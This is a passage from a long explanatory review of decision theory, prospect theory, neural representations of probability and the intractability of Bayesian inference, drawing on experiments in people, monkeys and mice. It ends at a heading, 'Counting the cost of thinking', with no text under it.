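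A third explanation is that people choose by drawing one sample or a few from the posterior, which can be sensible if every extra sample takes time. A single draw produces matching in each person as well as in the group. Someone who samples should sometimes switch when asked the same question again, while someone with a settled prior of their own should not. An experiment in which each child answers once cannot distinguish these explanations. In the courtyard task with the thrown ball, which had many trials per person, a noisy posterior explained people's answers better than matching did.

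Eberhardt and Danks asked researchers to state the decision rule in advance, which makes a Bayesian model easier to refute. In the study of film takings and life spans, researchers did this by assuming that people report the median of their posterior. Eberhardt and Danks did not conclude that Bayesian models are untestable.

### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

Other experiments test expected utility directly, by stating every probability so that nobody has to infer anything. The most famous problem comes from Allais, who devised it in the early 1950s with prizes of hundreds of millions of francs. Kahneman and Tversky published a version with smaller sums in 1979. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in Israeli pounds:

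| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| B | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| C | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

People first chose between A, a certain 2,400, and B, and 82% preferred A. They then chose between C and D, and 83% preferred D.

No utility function allows both preferences. With the utility of nothing set at zero, choosing A over B means that

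U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.66 × U(2,400)

and therefore that 0.34 × U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500). Choosing D over C means that 0.33 × U(2,500) > 0.34 × U(2,400), which is the exact opposite. Dislike of risk cannot reconcile them, because it is already part of the utility function.

These choices violate the independence axiom, which requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of the same third prize. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. People seem to care about them anyway, because they make the prize certain in option A.

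The Allais paradox depends heavily on the details of the experiment. In 2022 Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko combined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see the probabilities as a simple list instead of in stages. It tends to reverse when the risky option divides its probability equally between the best and worst prizes. Kahneman and Tversky's problem had hypothetical prizes and a middle prize only 4% below the top one, so its high rates are not typical.

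In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, people bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn without being told all the probabilities. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But when yellow also wins, most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

If people bet on whatever they think is more probable, the first choice means that P(red) > P(black). The second means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. Together, the choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom which states that a choice between two bets should not depend on what happens in cases where both pay the same. A yellow ball loses both bets in the first choice and wins both in the second, so it should not affect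 either choice.

Ellsberg's problem is more awkward for a Bayesian than Allais's because no single set of probabilities fits the Ellsberg choices, while someone who makes the Allais choices may still have consistent probabilities. One solution is to assume that the person has many priors, covering every mixture from 0 to 60 black balls, and judges each bet by its worst case. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". This reproduces both choices, but it gives up the idea that a belief is one number.

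Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) proposed that people avoid the unknown mixture partly because it is complicated. In their experiments, people chose among a simple lottery, more complex lotteries with known odds, and one much like Ellsberg's urn. The researchers concluded that a dislike of complexity is an important influence on these choices, separate from uncertainty about the probabilities.

### Prospect theory

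The best-known alternative to expected utility is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 and revised in 1992. It replaces both halves of the expected-utility formula. A value function takes the place of utility and applies to gains and losses instead of total wealth. In the 1992 version, with the values they estimated, it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

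The exponent makes each extra dollar count for slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 means that losing $100 hurts more than twice as much as winning $100 pleases, a pattern called loss aversion.

A weighting function takes the place of the probability. For gains it is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

and for losses the exponent is 0.69. A 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.19, and a 90% chance gets 0.71. Small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. Together the two functions produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern:

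| Prospect | Expected value | Value under prospect theory | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | Seeks risk |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $16.99 | Avoids risk |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.34 | Avoids risk |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.71 | Seeks risk |

This explains why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The theory also predicts the Allais choices. Raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% adds almost 0.09 to the weight, but raising it from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005. The single losing ticket is therefore enough to put people off option B but hardly matters in the choice between C and D.

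In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, in 13 languages. The original results held for 94% of the items, though the effects were somewhat weaker, so those questions reliably produce those answers. This is compatible with the evidence that the Allais pattern is fragile, because Ruggeri and colleagues changed only the currencies in the original questions, while the combined analysis covered many different prizes and probabilities.

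Some of the theory's finer predictions are in dispute. In the 1992 version, an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the other outcomes. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger reported in 2020 that their experiments refuted this. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, rejected their interpretation and their claim to novelty.

Prospect theory is a theory of choice and has no rule for learning from evidence. Someone could use Bayes' rule to conclude that an event has a 10% chance and still give it a weight of 0.19 when choosing.

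### Risk or complexity

The weighting function has much the same bend as people's probability judgments. Noise can produce that bend in judgments, so it might also produce it in choices. People may simply find it hard to work out what a lottery is worth, rather than having special feelings about risk.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this idea by removing the risk. In the main experiment, 184 people put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. One set had $25 in each of 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other version, which Oprea called a mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Taste for risk can't affect the value of a certain $22.50, so any other valuation of the mirror is a mistake. Everyone valued both versions,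 in random order, by choosing repeatedly between the boxes and a sure amount that rose in $1 steps.

People valued the riskless mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They paid too much for a certain 10% of $25 and too little for a certain 90% of it, and did the reverse for losses. This fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed both effects more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. If the fourfold pattern came from attitudes to risk, people should show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, yet only 14% did.

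Oprea concluded that much of the pattern is a response to complexity. He suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly and fall back on a rough valuation. Hard arithmetic does not seem to be the main cause, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. When university students played for five times the usual stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

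In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) attributed Oprea's results to a confusing experiment. Before the main tasks, participants answered multiple-choice questions about how lotteries and mirrors paid, and 75% made at least one mistake. Among those who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. On the research blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

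Confusion could produce the fourfold pattern by itself. The mirror of a 10% chance is worth $2.50, near the bottom of a scale that runs up to $25, so careless answers will mostly be too high. If four-fifths of people answer correctly and the rest pick amounts at random, the average answer will be $4.50 instead of $2.50 for the mirror of a 10% chance, and $20.50 instead of $22.50 for the mirror of a 90% chance. The median will be correct in both cases. Simonsohn argues that carelessness could also explain the correlation between the two versions, since a person who is careless in one is likely to be careless in the other.

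In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea pointed out that the questions were meant to train people, who could try again until they were right and who made fewer mistakes as they went on. Using averages instead of medians also changes the results. Among people who made no mistakes in training, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the true values in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about three-quarters of the individual valuations that were wrong. The correlation between valuations of lotteries and mirrors also remained strong in this group.

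The reply shows that people who passed the training questions also make mirror errors. It does not rule out careless answers as the explanation, because they would also produce a wrong average and a correct median. A simple choice between two options would be a better test, because random answers would then push the results towards an even split instead of imitating prospect theory. The evidence from such choices is mixed. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices between mirrors as between lotteries. Data Colada describes one by George Wu in which people took more risks with lotteries for unlikely gains than for likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

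If complexity explains these choices, people depart from expected utility because of trouble with the calculation rather than unusual preferences. Expected utility would still fail to describe how people choose, since people who undervalue a guaranteed $22.50 are not maximising anything they plausibly want.

### Models learned from choices

Researchers wrote all of these theories by hand and then looked for data that fit. A newer method starts with a very large set of choices and trains a neural network to predict them. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues applied it to people's choices between roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They began with expected utility and let a network learn the utility function. Then they relaxed the theory, first by adding a learned probability weighting function and later by letting people's treatment of one gamble depend on the other. The learned functions resembled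 those that economists had proposed, but more flexible models predicted choices better. A compact model that did well switched between two utility functions and two probability weighting functions depending on the gambles, so one fixed set of preferences seems too simple to explain how people choose.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, studied tasks in which the chooser has to learn from rewards. In one, monkeys chose between two options, A and B. One was rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped without warning. For a Bayesian who knows this, getting nothing from A is exactly as strong evidence that B is better as getting a reward from B, because both have a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Reinforcement learning models instead keep a running value for each option, and after each choice they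 move the chosen option's value part of the way towards the reward it produced.

The networks were recurrent, meaning they carried information forward from one trial to the next. They were also tiny, with as few as one to four units, each holding a single number that changed as the animal learned. Ji-An and colleagues compared them with more than 30 conventional models on data from monkeys, rats and mice. On trials left out of training, the networks predicted the animals' choices better than every conventional model, including ideal Bayesian observers with the structure of the task built in.

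Because the networks were small, the researchers could plot how each outcome changed an animal's preference. In the network fitted to one monkey, an unrewarded choice moved the preference towards indifference, whereas the Bayesian model requires it to move towards the other option. The value of an unrewarded option also drifted towards the value of the other one, a pattern that no standard model contained. An ordinary reinforcement-learning model with this drift added predicted almost as well as a two-unit network.

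The human results are less relevant to Bayesian models, because the plots of the human tasks in a 2024 preprint by Ji-An and colleagues compare the networks only with reinforcement-learning models. The evidence that the networks outperform Bayesian observers therefore comes from animals. Modeling people's choices in three tasks took larger networks, usually with 5 to 20 units, although networks with only two to four still beat conventional models that tracked the same number of quantities. The networks also needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to overtake the simpler models, until the researchers trained each small network with the help of a large one that had learned from all the animals.

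In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used Peterson's method of relaxing a theory in steps to find what conventional models of human learning leave out. They collected over 600,000 choices from 862 people, who repeatedly picked one of four options whose payoffs drifted over time. They then tested each model on people whose choices it had not been fitted to. The scores below are the typical probability a model gave to the option a person chose next. Guessing would score 25%.

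| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best conventional reinforcement-learning model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but a network learns the update rules | 60.8% |
| Updates can also depend on the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| General recurrent network with no imposed structure | 68.3% |

The conventional model's weakness was its lack of a separate memory rather than its formulas, since better update rules hardly helped. It reduces everything a person has seen of an option to one running value. If an option pays 80 points and then 60, that value ends up higher than if it pays 40 and then 60, and the model is more likely to choose it again. People did the opposite and preferred options whose payoffs had just risen. They also stayed with one option for long stretches and occasionally tried all four in turn. Only the model with a separate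 memory reproduced these habits well.

If a network predicts choices better than a theory does, behaviour contains regularities that the theory doesn't capture. This is a stronger result than one handmade model beating another, because it also indicates roughly how much is left to explain. When Ji-An and colleagues simulated Bayesian and reinforcement-learning agents, the networks predicted choices only as well as the model that had generated them. The networks' advantage with real animals therefore suggests that the conventional models are missing something, and that the advantage isn't due to flexibility alone.

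The network's accuracy does not show that the brain works like the network, or that the missing part concerns inference. An animal could update its beliefs by Bayes' rule but also tend to repeat its last choice or favour one side, and a network would capture those habits along with the learning. Accuracy also cannot decide between two models that predict equally well, such as the memory model and the general network in the table. Eckstein and colleagues have some independent support for the memory model, because one of its internal quantities predicted people's response times, which were not used to train it. But they fitted a single model to everyone. A network with a memory can detect differences between people from their early choices, so part of its advantage may come from those differences and not from how each person learns.

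## Whether the brain represents and computes with probabilities

A neural network can predict an animal's choices without working the way the animal's brain does. To find out whether brains represent probabilities, researchers have to record brain activity. They also need a theory of how neurons could represent a whole probability distribution in order to interpret the recordings. The two leading theories are population codes and neural sampling.

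### Population codes

In a hypothetical group of neurons that respond to the height of a block, each neuron fires most for its own preferred height and less for others. Its tuning curve plots its average response against height. The number of spikes varies around this average from one occasion to the next, so the height can't be identified from a single neuron's response, but given the whole group's activity, some heights are more likely than others.

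In 2006 Wei Ji Ma and colleagues showed that this variability can make Bayesian calculation easy. In the simplest version of their theory, the variance of each neuron's spike count equals its average. The preferred heights are also evenly spread, so that every height produces the same total activity on average. If neuron i has the tuning curve fᵢ and fires rᵢ spikes, then

log likelihood of a height = sum over neurons of rᵢ × log fᵢ(height) + a constant

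The spike counts enter the log likelihood as a sum. If one group of neurons responds to sight and another to touch, with matching tuning curves, a third group can add their spikes neuron by neuron. This adds the two log likelihoods, which multiplies the likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires.

When the tuning curves are Gaussian, the likelihood is Gaussian. It peaks at the average of the neurons' preferred heights, weighted by their spike counts, and its variance is the squared width of the tuning curves divided by the total number of spikes. If the tuning curves are 4 mm wide, sixteen spikes from sight, centred on 55 mm, give a variance of 1 mm², and four spikes from touch, centred on 57 mm, give a variance of 4 mm². The combined 20 spikes are centred on 55.4 mm with a variance of 0.8 mm². Weighting sight and touch by their reliability gives the same estimate, but the neurons don't have to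 calculate any weights, because a clearer view produces more spikes and so counts for more.

### Neural sampling

In the other theory, activity at any moment stands for one possible interpretation of the scene, and over time each interpretation appears in proportion to its probability. The average activity then gives the best estimate, and the spread gives the uncertainty. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The paper treats the neurons' voltages as samples, with a new independent sample about every 20 milliseconds. Half a second would provide 25 samples, enough to estimate the average to within about a fifth of the posterior's standard deviation.

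The theory explains why neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Other theories treat this variability as noise. The theory also predicts when the variability should change. A blank screen provides no evidence, so activity should range over the whole prior. A picture should narrow the range, and a high-contrast picture should narrow it more. Rotating a striped pattern should change the average response but hardly affect the variability, because a tilted pattern is no more ambiguous than an upright one.

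Orbán and colleagues found all three effects in recordings from cats or monkeys. They had set most of their model's parameters from natural image statistics and tuned only three to the recordings, which makes the match more impressive. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) found further support in monkeys.

However, raising the contrast also makes neurons fire more, which is how a population code would express greater certainty. Hénaff and colleagues (2020) observe in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* that researchers still disagree about which aspect of neural activity represents uncertainty. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) note in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* that the two theories do not necessarily conflict, and that studies of sampling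 have seldom tested whether the variability affects an animal's behavior.

Studies based on population codes have tested this more often. In 2015 Ruben van Bergen and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at striped patterns. From each trial's brain activity, they calculated a probability distribution over the pattern's tilt, using a model of how the visual cortex responds to tilt. When the distribution was wider, people's reports of the tilt varied more. In 2020 Edgar Walker and colleagues found that uncertainty decoded from monkeys' visual cortex helped predict how the monkeys categorised a pattern, even when the image stayed the same. The image's contrast could not explain that result, but changes in the monkey's attention might.

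### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of how brain areas might carry out inference together. Higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, which subtract them from the incoming signal and send back only the error. The higher areas then revise their interpretation to reduce the error. If errors are weighted by their reliability and all the noise is Gaussian, this process can settle on the most probable interpretation. The main evidence for the theory is that neurons respond strongly to a stimulus that breaks a pattern. But the response may be strong only because the neurons have adapted to the repeated stimulus and not to the new one.

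Experimenters can separate these explanations by making a change predictable. An animal that repeatedly sees the sequence A, A, A, B should come to expect the B, although B differs from what came before. An occasional A, A, A, A is then a surprise with no change in the stimulus. *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* reports an experiment of this type with mice and monkeys. Surprises without a change produced responses only in higher areas, not in the early visual areas where many versions of the theory place the calculation. More than half of all neurons still responded strongly to the predictable change, and the researchers found no sign of subtraction when they manipulated the inhibitory neurons that might perform it. These results count against the idea that early areas subtract what the animal expects to happen next. But experiments on sequences do not test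 the original theory, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. As *Spatial predictive coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) points out, that theory was about predicting one part of an image from the rest.

### Searching the mouse brain for a prior

Most recordings cover a few brain areas, and different laboratories use different tasks. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of neuroscience laboratories in several countries, instead trained 139 mice on one task and recorded from 242 brain regions. Findling, Hubert and colleagues used these data to find out where the brain represents its prior in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025).

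A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn a drop of water. For the first 90 trials, both sides were equally likely. The pattern then appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, after which the favoured side switched without a cue. On about one trial in nine, the pattern had zero contrast, making it invisible, so the mouse could only rely on what it had learned about the current block.

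On the invisible trials, the mice were right 58.7% of the time. Findling and colleagues compared them with a simulated observer that knew how the blocks worked, used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each side, and chose each side with that probability. It was right 61.1% of the time. After a switch, the mice recovered about half as fast, with a decay constant of 4.97 trials against 2.43 for the observer. (The decay constant is the time it takes for the shortfall to shrink to 37% of its initial size.)

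The mice therefore came close to the simulated observer, but that observer used probability matching. An observer with the same beliefs and the best decision rule would have scored higher, so the comparison makes the mice look closer to optimal than they were.

Findling and colleagues looked for the prior in brain activity from the half-second before each pattern appeared, when the mice were holding the wheel still. They used linear regression to predict the Bayes-optimal prior (the simulated observer's estimate) from the activity in each region. Ordinary significance tests are misleading here because the prior and the recordings both drift slowly, and any two drifting quantities can appear related. So they generated fake sequences of trials by the same rules, calculated the Bayes-optimal prior for each, and tried to decode those priors from the real activity. They counted a result only if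 the prior for the real sequence was easier to decode than the priors for 95% of the fake sequences.

By this standard, 73 of the 242 regions carried information about the prior, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A stricter analysis, which also used images of activity across the surface of the cortex in six mice, left 58 regions. They ranged from the relay station between the eyes and the cortex to areas that control movement. On trials where the stimulus was invisible, mice were more likely to choose the right side when the decoded prior favoured it.

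A mouse might also lean or look towards the side it expects, so the brain activity might reflect its posture or gaze. Findling and colleagues could predict the prior from video of the mouse's body in 65 of 171 sessions. They subtracted the part of the prior they could predict from the video and tried to decode the remainder from brain activity. The regions that were most informative about the prior were also most informative about the remainder. A similar check on eye position gave the same result for the early visual areas.

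### A running average in place of Bayes' rule

None of this shows that the mice calculated the Bayes-optimal prior, and Findling and colleagues found that they probably did not. A simpler model explained the animals' choices better. In this model, the mouse keeps a running average of its own recent actions, in which each action counts for less as it recedes into the past:

new estimate for the right = old estimate + α × (action − old estimate)

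Here the action is 1 for right and 0 for left. The learning rate, α, is the share of the gap that the mouse closes on each trial. The typical decay constant was 5.45 trials, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.18. The mouse does not need to know that there are blocks, how long they last or how strongly they favour one side.

The heuristic works because a mouse that can usually see the pattern usually goes to the correct side, so its recent actions are a fairly good record of where the patterns have been. Using it lowered performance by only 1.9% compared with the Bayes-optimal prior, partly because the mice averaged their past actions over a nearly optimal number of trials.

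For the same reason, a brain that follows the heuristic can look Bayesian to someone decoding it. If the running average has a correlation of 0.8 with the Bayes-optimal prior and accounts for 30% of the variation in a region's activity, the prior will account for about 19% (0.8² × 30%), even if no neuron encodes it. The fake sequences cannot reveal this mistake, because activity that follows the mouse's real actions will be related to the real Bayes-optimal prior and not to the priors computed from the fake sequences.

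The researchers could distinguish the Bayesian from the running average after an error, when the two estimates move in opposite directions. Suppose a mouse puts the probability of the right side at 70% and the pattern then appears on the right. The mouse gets water if it chose correctly and a burst of noise and a delay if it didn't, so either way it can work out where the pattern was. A Bayesian would raise its estimate for the right by the same amount whichever way it had gone. The running average moves toward the side the mouse chose. With a learning rate of 0.18, it rises to 75% if the mouse went right but falls to 57% if it went left.

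A mouse that follows its own past actions should therefore do worse on an invisible trial after an error than after a correct choice. A mouse that is Bayesian, or that averages the positions of past patterns, should show no such gap. The mice did worse after errors. Findling and colleagues then simulated choices by always picking the side favoured by the prior they had decoded from the brain, and these choices were also worse after errors. They had trained the decoder to reproduce the Bayes-optimal prior, which produces no gap, so the gap must have come from the neural activity.

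Three other results support the running average. The decoded prior depended on at least the last five actions, so it was not just a trace of the latest one. In sessions where the mouse's behaviour depended on a longer run of past actions, its neural activity generally did too. The running average was easier to decode than the Bayes-optimal prior. But the researchers could not say which regions carried the running average, because that required generating fake sequences of actions, which would have needed an exact model of how mice behave. The count of 73 regions is therefore for the Bayes-optimal prior, which the mice probably do not compute.

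### How quickly people learn

A learning rate that never changes is a poor imitation of Bayes' rule when someone starts out knowing little and gradually learns more. The Bayesian rule for estimating a fixed quantity from noisy observations, called the Kalman filter, has the same form as the running average, but its learning rate changes:

learning rate = variance of current estimate / (variance of current estimate + variance of noise)

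If the two variances are equal at first, the learning rate is 1/2 for the first observation, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. Each observation makes the estimate more certain, so the next one should move it less.

Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, tested whether people adjust their learning rates in this way. Fifty people played a game in which they dropped a cage from a boat to catch crabs. They visited six places around an island, for ten drops at a time. At each visit the crabs gathered around a new point, which people had to estimate from where the crabs appeared after each drop. In two places, this point could be almost anywhere but the crabs appeared very close to it, so it was best to move the cage most of the way to the first crabs seen. In two others, the point was always near the centre and the crabs scattered widely,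 so it was best to move the cage only a little. The other two places were in between.

The first drop was always in the centre, and the chance of crabs appearing at any given distance from it was the same in all six places. If people moved the cage further after the first drop in one place than in another, they must have been using what they remembered from earlier visits.

People adapted at both speeds. Within a visit, their learning rates fell as they gained information. Over the whole game, they also learned to start visits with higher learning rates in places where the crabs scattered less. A second experiment, with 53 people in a brain scanner, had the same results and showed more clearly that the differences between places grew with experience. As people arrived at a place, patterns of activity in the central orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, increasingly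 reflected which learning rate the place required. These patterns may instead have reflected how widely the crabs scattered there, since the two were correlated.

But people did not follow the Kalman filter. In both experiments, the best-fitting model had a starting learning rate for each place, which then rose or fell with the size of recent errors. In the first experiment, the Kalman filter fitted worse than a model with a constant learning rate throughout a visit. People's learning rates levelled off at about 0.3, when they should have kept falling towards zero.

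This rules out a Bayesian who knows that the crabs' central point stays fixed during a visit. A Bayesian who suspects that it moves should never stop learning. If they think it shifts after each drop with a variance about 13% of the noise variance, their best learning rate also settles at 0.3. Simoens and colleagues did not report asking people whether they believed the point moved. As with the mice, people's learning was sensitive to the structure of the task, but a simple rule described it better than the standard Bayesian calculation.

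### What decoding can prove

Findling and colleagues still interpret their results as support for Bayesian inference throughout the brain. If the brain combined the prior with the evidence only just before a decision, the prior would not need to be represented in early sensory areas. But they found it there, and further analysis suggested that information about it flowed in loops between higher and lower areas. One would expect this if the brain works like a large Bayesian network, in which any part can inform any other. They could also decode the log odds of the prior from a weighted sum of activity in 92 regions, as a population code requires.

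The analysis of loops tests only whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another, which is weaker evidence than interfering with one region and watching the other. The log odds of the prior are also hard to tell apart from a tendency to go right, because a prior over two sides is a single number. Findling and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior is too simple to distinguish well between the proposed codes. They also accept that others might call the signal preparation for movement, or attention, but reply that the name matters less than the fact that the signal predicts choices and depends on several past actions. A running average of past actions would do the same even if it never entered into Bayes' rule.

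Not all studies find the prior in early sensory areas. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) trained mice to distinguish tones when one answer earned a larger reward. They could decode the sound from the auditory cortex regardless of the rewards the mice expected. Their result might differ because they varied the rewards and not how often each sound occurred.

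A more general objection is that activity can contain information about uncertainty without the brain using it as a probability. In *Is perception probabilistic?* (2021), two researchers defend the idea that perception represents probabilities, and two others, Dobromir Rahnev and the philosopher Ned Block, oppose it. Rahnev and Block imagine a single-celled organism with two sensors. One detects a molecule given off by food, and the other detects a different molecule whose concentration happens to be higher when the first sensor is more precise. The organism moves forward whenever the sum of the two signals is high enough. An experimenter could use one sensor's signal to work out the average of a distribution over the distance to the food, and the other's to work out its variance, and could correctly report that the organism's behaviour depends on both. But the organism doesn't represent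 distance at all, so it can't be assigning probabilities to different distances.

Rahnev and Block think all the existing evidence is of this kind. They suspect that perception delivers a single best guess with a rough measure of its uncertainty. The defenders, Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison, reply that the decoding experiments show more than a best guess, because behaviour followed the decoded uncertainty and obvious substitutes such as contrast could not explain this. But they accept that a best guess and a measure of spread could explain most of the results, and that nobody has yet shown that richer distributions are available outside perceptual circuits. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, also favour the Bayesian view in principle but conclude that there is not enough behavioural evidence for it.

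Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, argue that the usual definitions cannot settle the dispute, because a theorist can always find assumptions under which a given response counts as Bayesian. Requiring the response to be optimal does not help, since a statistician can use probabilities and still respond suboptimally because their model is mistaken. They propose two tests instead.

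The first test is whether the signal for uncertainty is the same whatever causes the uncertainty, such as fog, darkness or a brief glimpse. A signal that only tracks contrast would fail. Results so far are mixed. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex tracked confidence in the same way whichever sense the evidence came from. But the people who averaged tilted patterns allowed for noise in seeing and not for noise in their own averaging, so at least some of what guides human behaviour depends on the source of the uncertainty.

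The second test is whether the animal can use the signal in a new task that it would otherwise find hard to learn. In the mouse experiment, researchers could start giving three times as much water for correct choices on the left as for correct choices on the right. A mouse that treats its estimate as a probability should then go right on an invisible trial only if it thinks the right side is more than 75% likely, and it should need little practice to do so. A mouse that only tends to repeat its recent actions would have to learn the new task from scratch.

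## The cost of exact inference and the bounded models that replace it

The laboratory tasks described so far are small. A mouse tracks one probability, and a person guessing which urn a marble came from compares two hypotheses. Everyday problems involve many uncertain quantities, and the exact Bayesian calculation can be too long for any brain or computer to finish. If people follow Bayes' rule outside the laboratory, they must use shortcuts, and different shortcuts produce different errors.

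### Why exact inference is out of reach

Suppose a doctor is considering a set of diseases and symptoms, each either present or absent in a patient. With n of these yes-or-no variables, there are 2^n possible combinations, and a full table of joint probabilities needs an entry for each one. That means 1,024 entries for ten variables and over a billion for 30. For 300 variables, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible hypotheses about how the variables are related grows even faster. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that six variables allow over 3 million possible causal diagrams.

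Belief networks, another name for the Bayesian networks in the death penalty example, take up much less room. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, its table needs at most eight numbers, so 300 variables need at most 2,400. But calculations with a compact network aren't always short. In a chain where each variable depends only on the one before, the calculation can go from one end to the other, handling one variable at a time. If the arrows form many interlocking loops, the calculation has to handle combinations of variables, and there are soon too many to manage.

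In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that inference in belief networks is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method that always solved it would also provide a quick method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A method is quick in this sense if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

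A seating plan shows how inference can be this hard. A hundred wedding guests will sit at two tables, and the couple has a long list of requests such as "Anna at the first table, or Ben at the second, or Carla at the first". Anyone can check a finished plan in minutes, but problems of this type are NP-hard to solve. Suppose instead that each guest chose a table by tossing a coin, and someone who was not there hears that every request was met and tries to infer where everyone sat. Any arrangement with a posterior probability above zero meets every request, so a fast general method for Bayesian inference would also solve the couple's seating problem quickly.

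### Why approximation does not remove the problem

Many Bayesian modellers reply that the mind only approximates the calculation. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) objects that approximation is generally intractable too. Its example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of true and false values for several hypotheses that has the highest posterior probability. This is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low. In the seating puzzle, a plan that breaks only one request has a posterior probability of zero, even though it is close to a plan that works.

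Sampling has the same difficulty. One could toss a coin for every guest and discard any plan that breaks a request. The remaining plans would be perfect samples from the posterior. But if only one plan in a billion satisfies every request, each sample takes about a billion attempts. Better methods are faster on many problems, but none is fast on all of them. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) describes computing posteriors as intractable in general, whether exactly or by sampling.

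Yet modellers' sampling programs often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues attribute this to the problems the modellers choose. For instance, exact inference is feasible when a network has a low tree width, roughly the number of variables that the calculation must handle together. For yes-or-no variables, the number of steps grows roughly as n × 2^(w+1), where n is the number of variables and w is the tree width. With 300 variables, that is about 4,800 steps for a width of 3 and about 7 × 10^17 for a width of 50. Kwisthout and colleagues ask modellers to state such restrictions openly and to argue that the problems people face satisfy them. They see great potential in Bayesian models and don't think the challenge is insurmountable.

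The reply that people only behave as if they did the calculation does not help if the model is supposed to match behaviour on every problem it covers, because whatever people were really doing would then be a quick method for solving an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues therefore require "as if" explanations to be tractable too, and propose a way to meet that requirement.

Another reply is to give up the guarantee that approximation algorithms typically provide in computer science, which is that the answer will be within some bound of the best one (Kwisthout, 2015). A mind that samples for half a second and then stops has no such guarantee, but it always finishes on time. The question is then how good its answers are on the problems people usually meet, and whether better ones would be worth the wait.

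### Counting the cost of thinking

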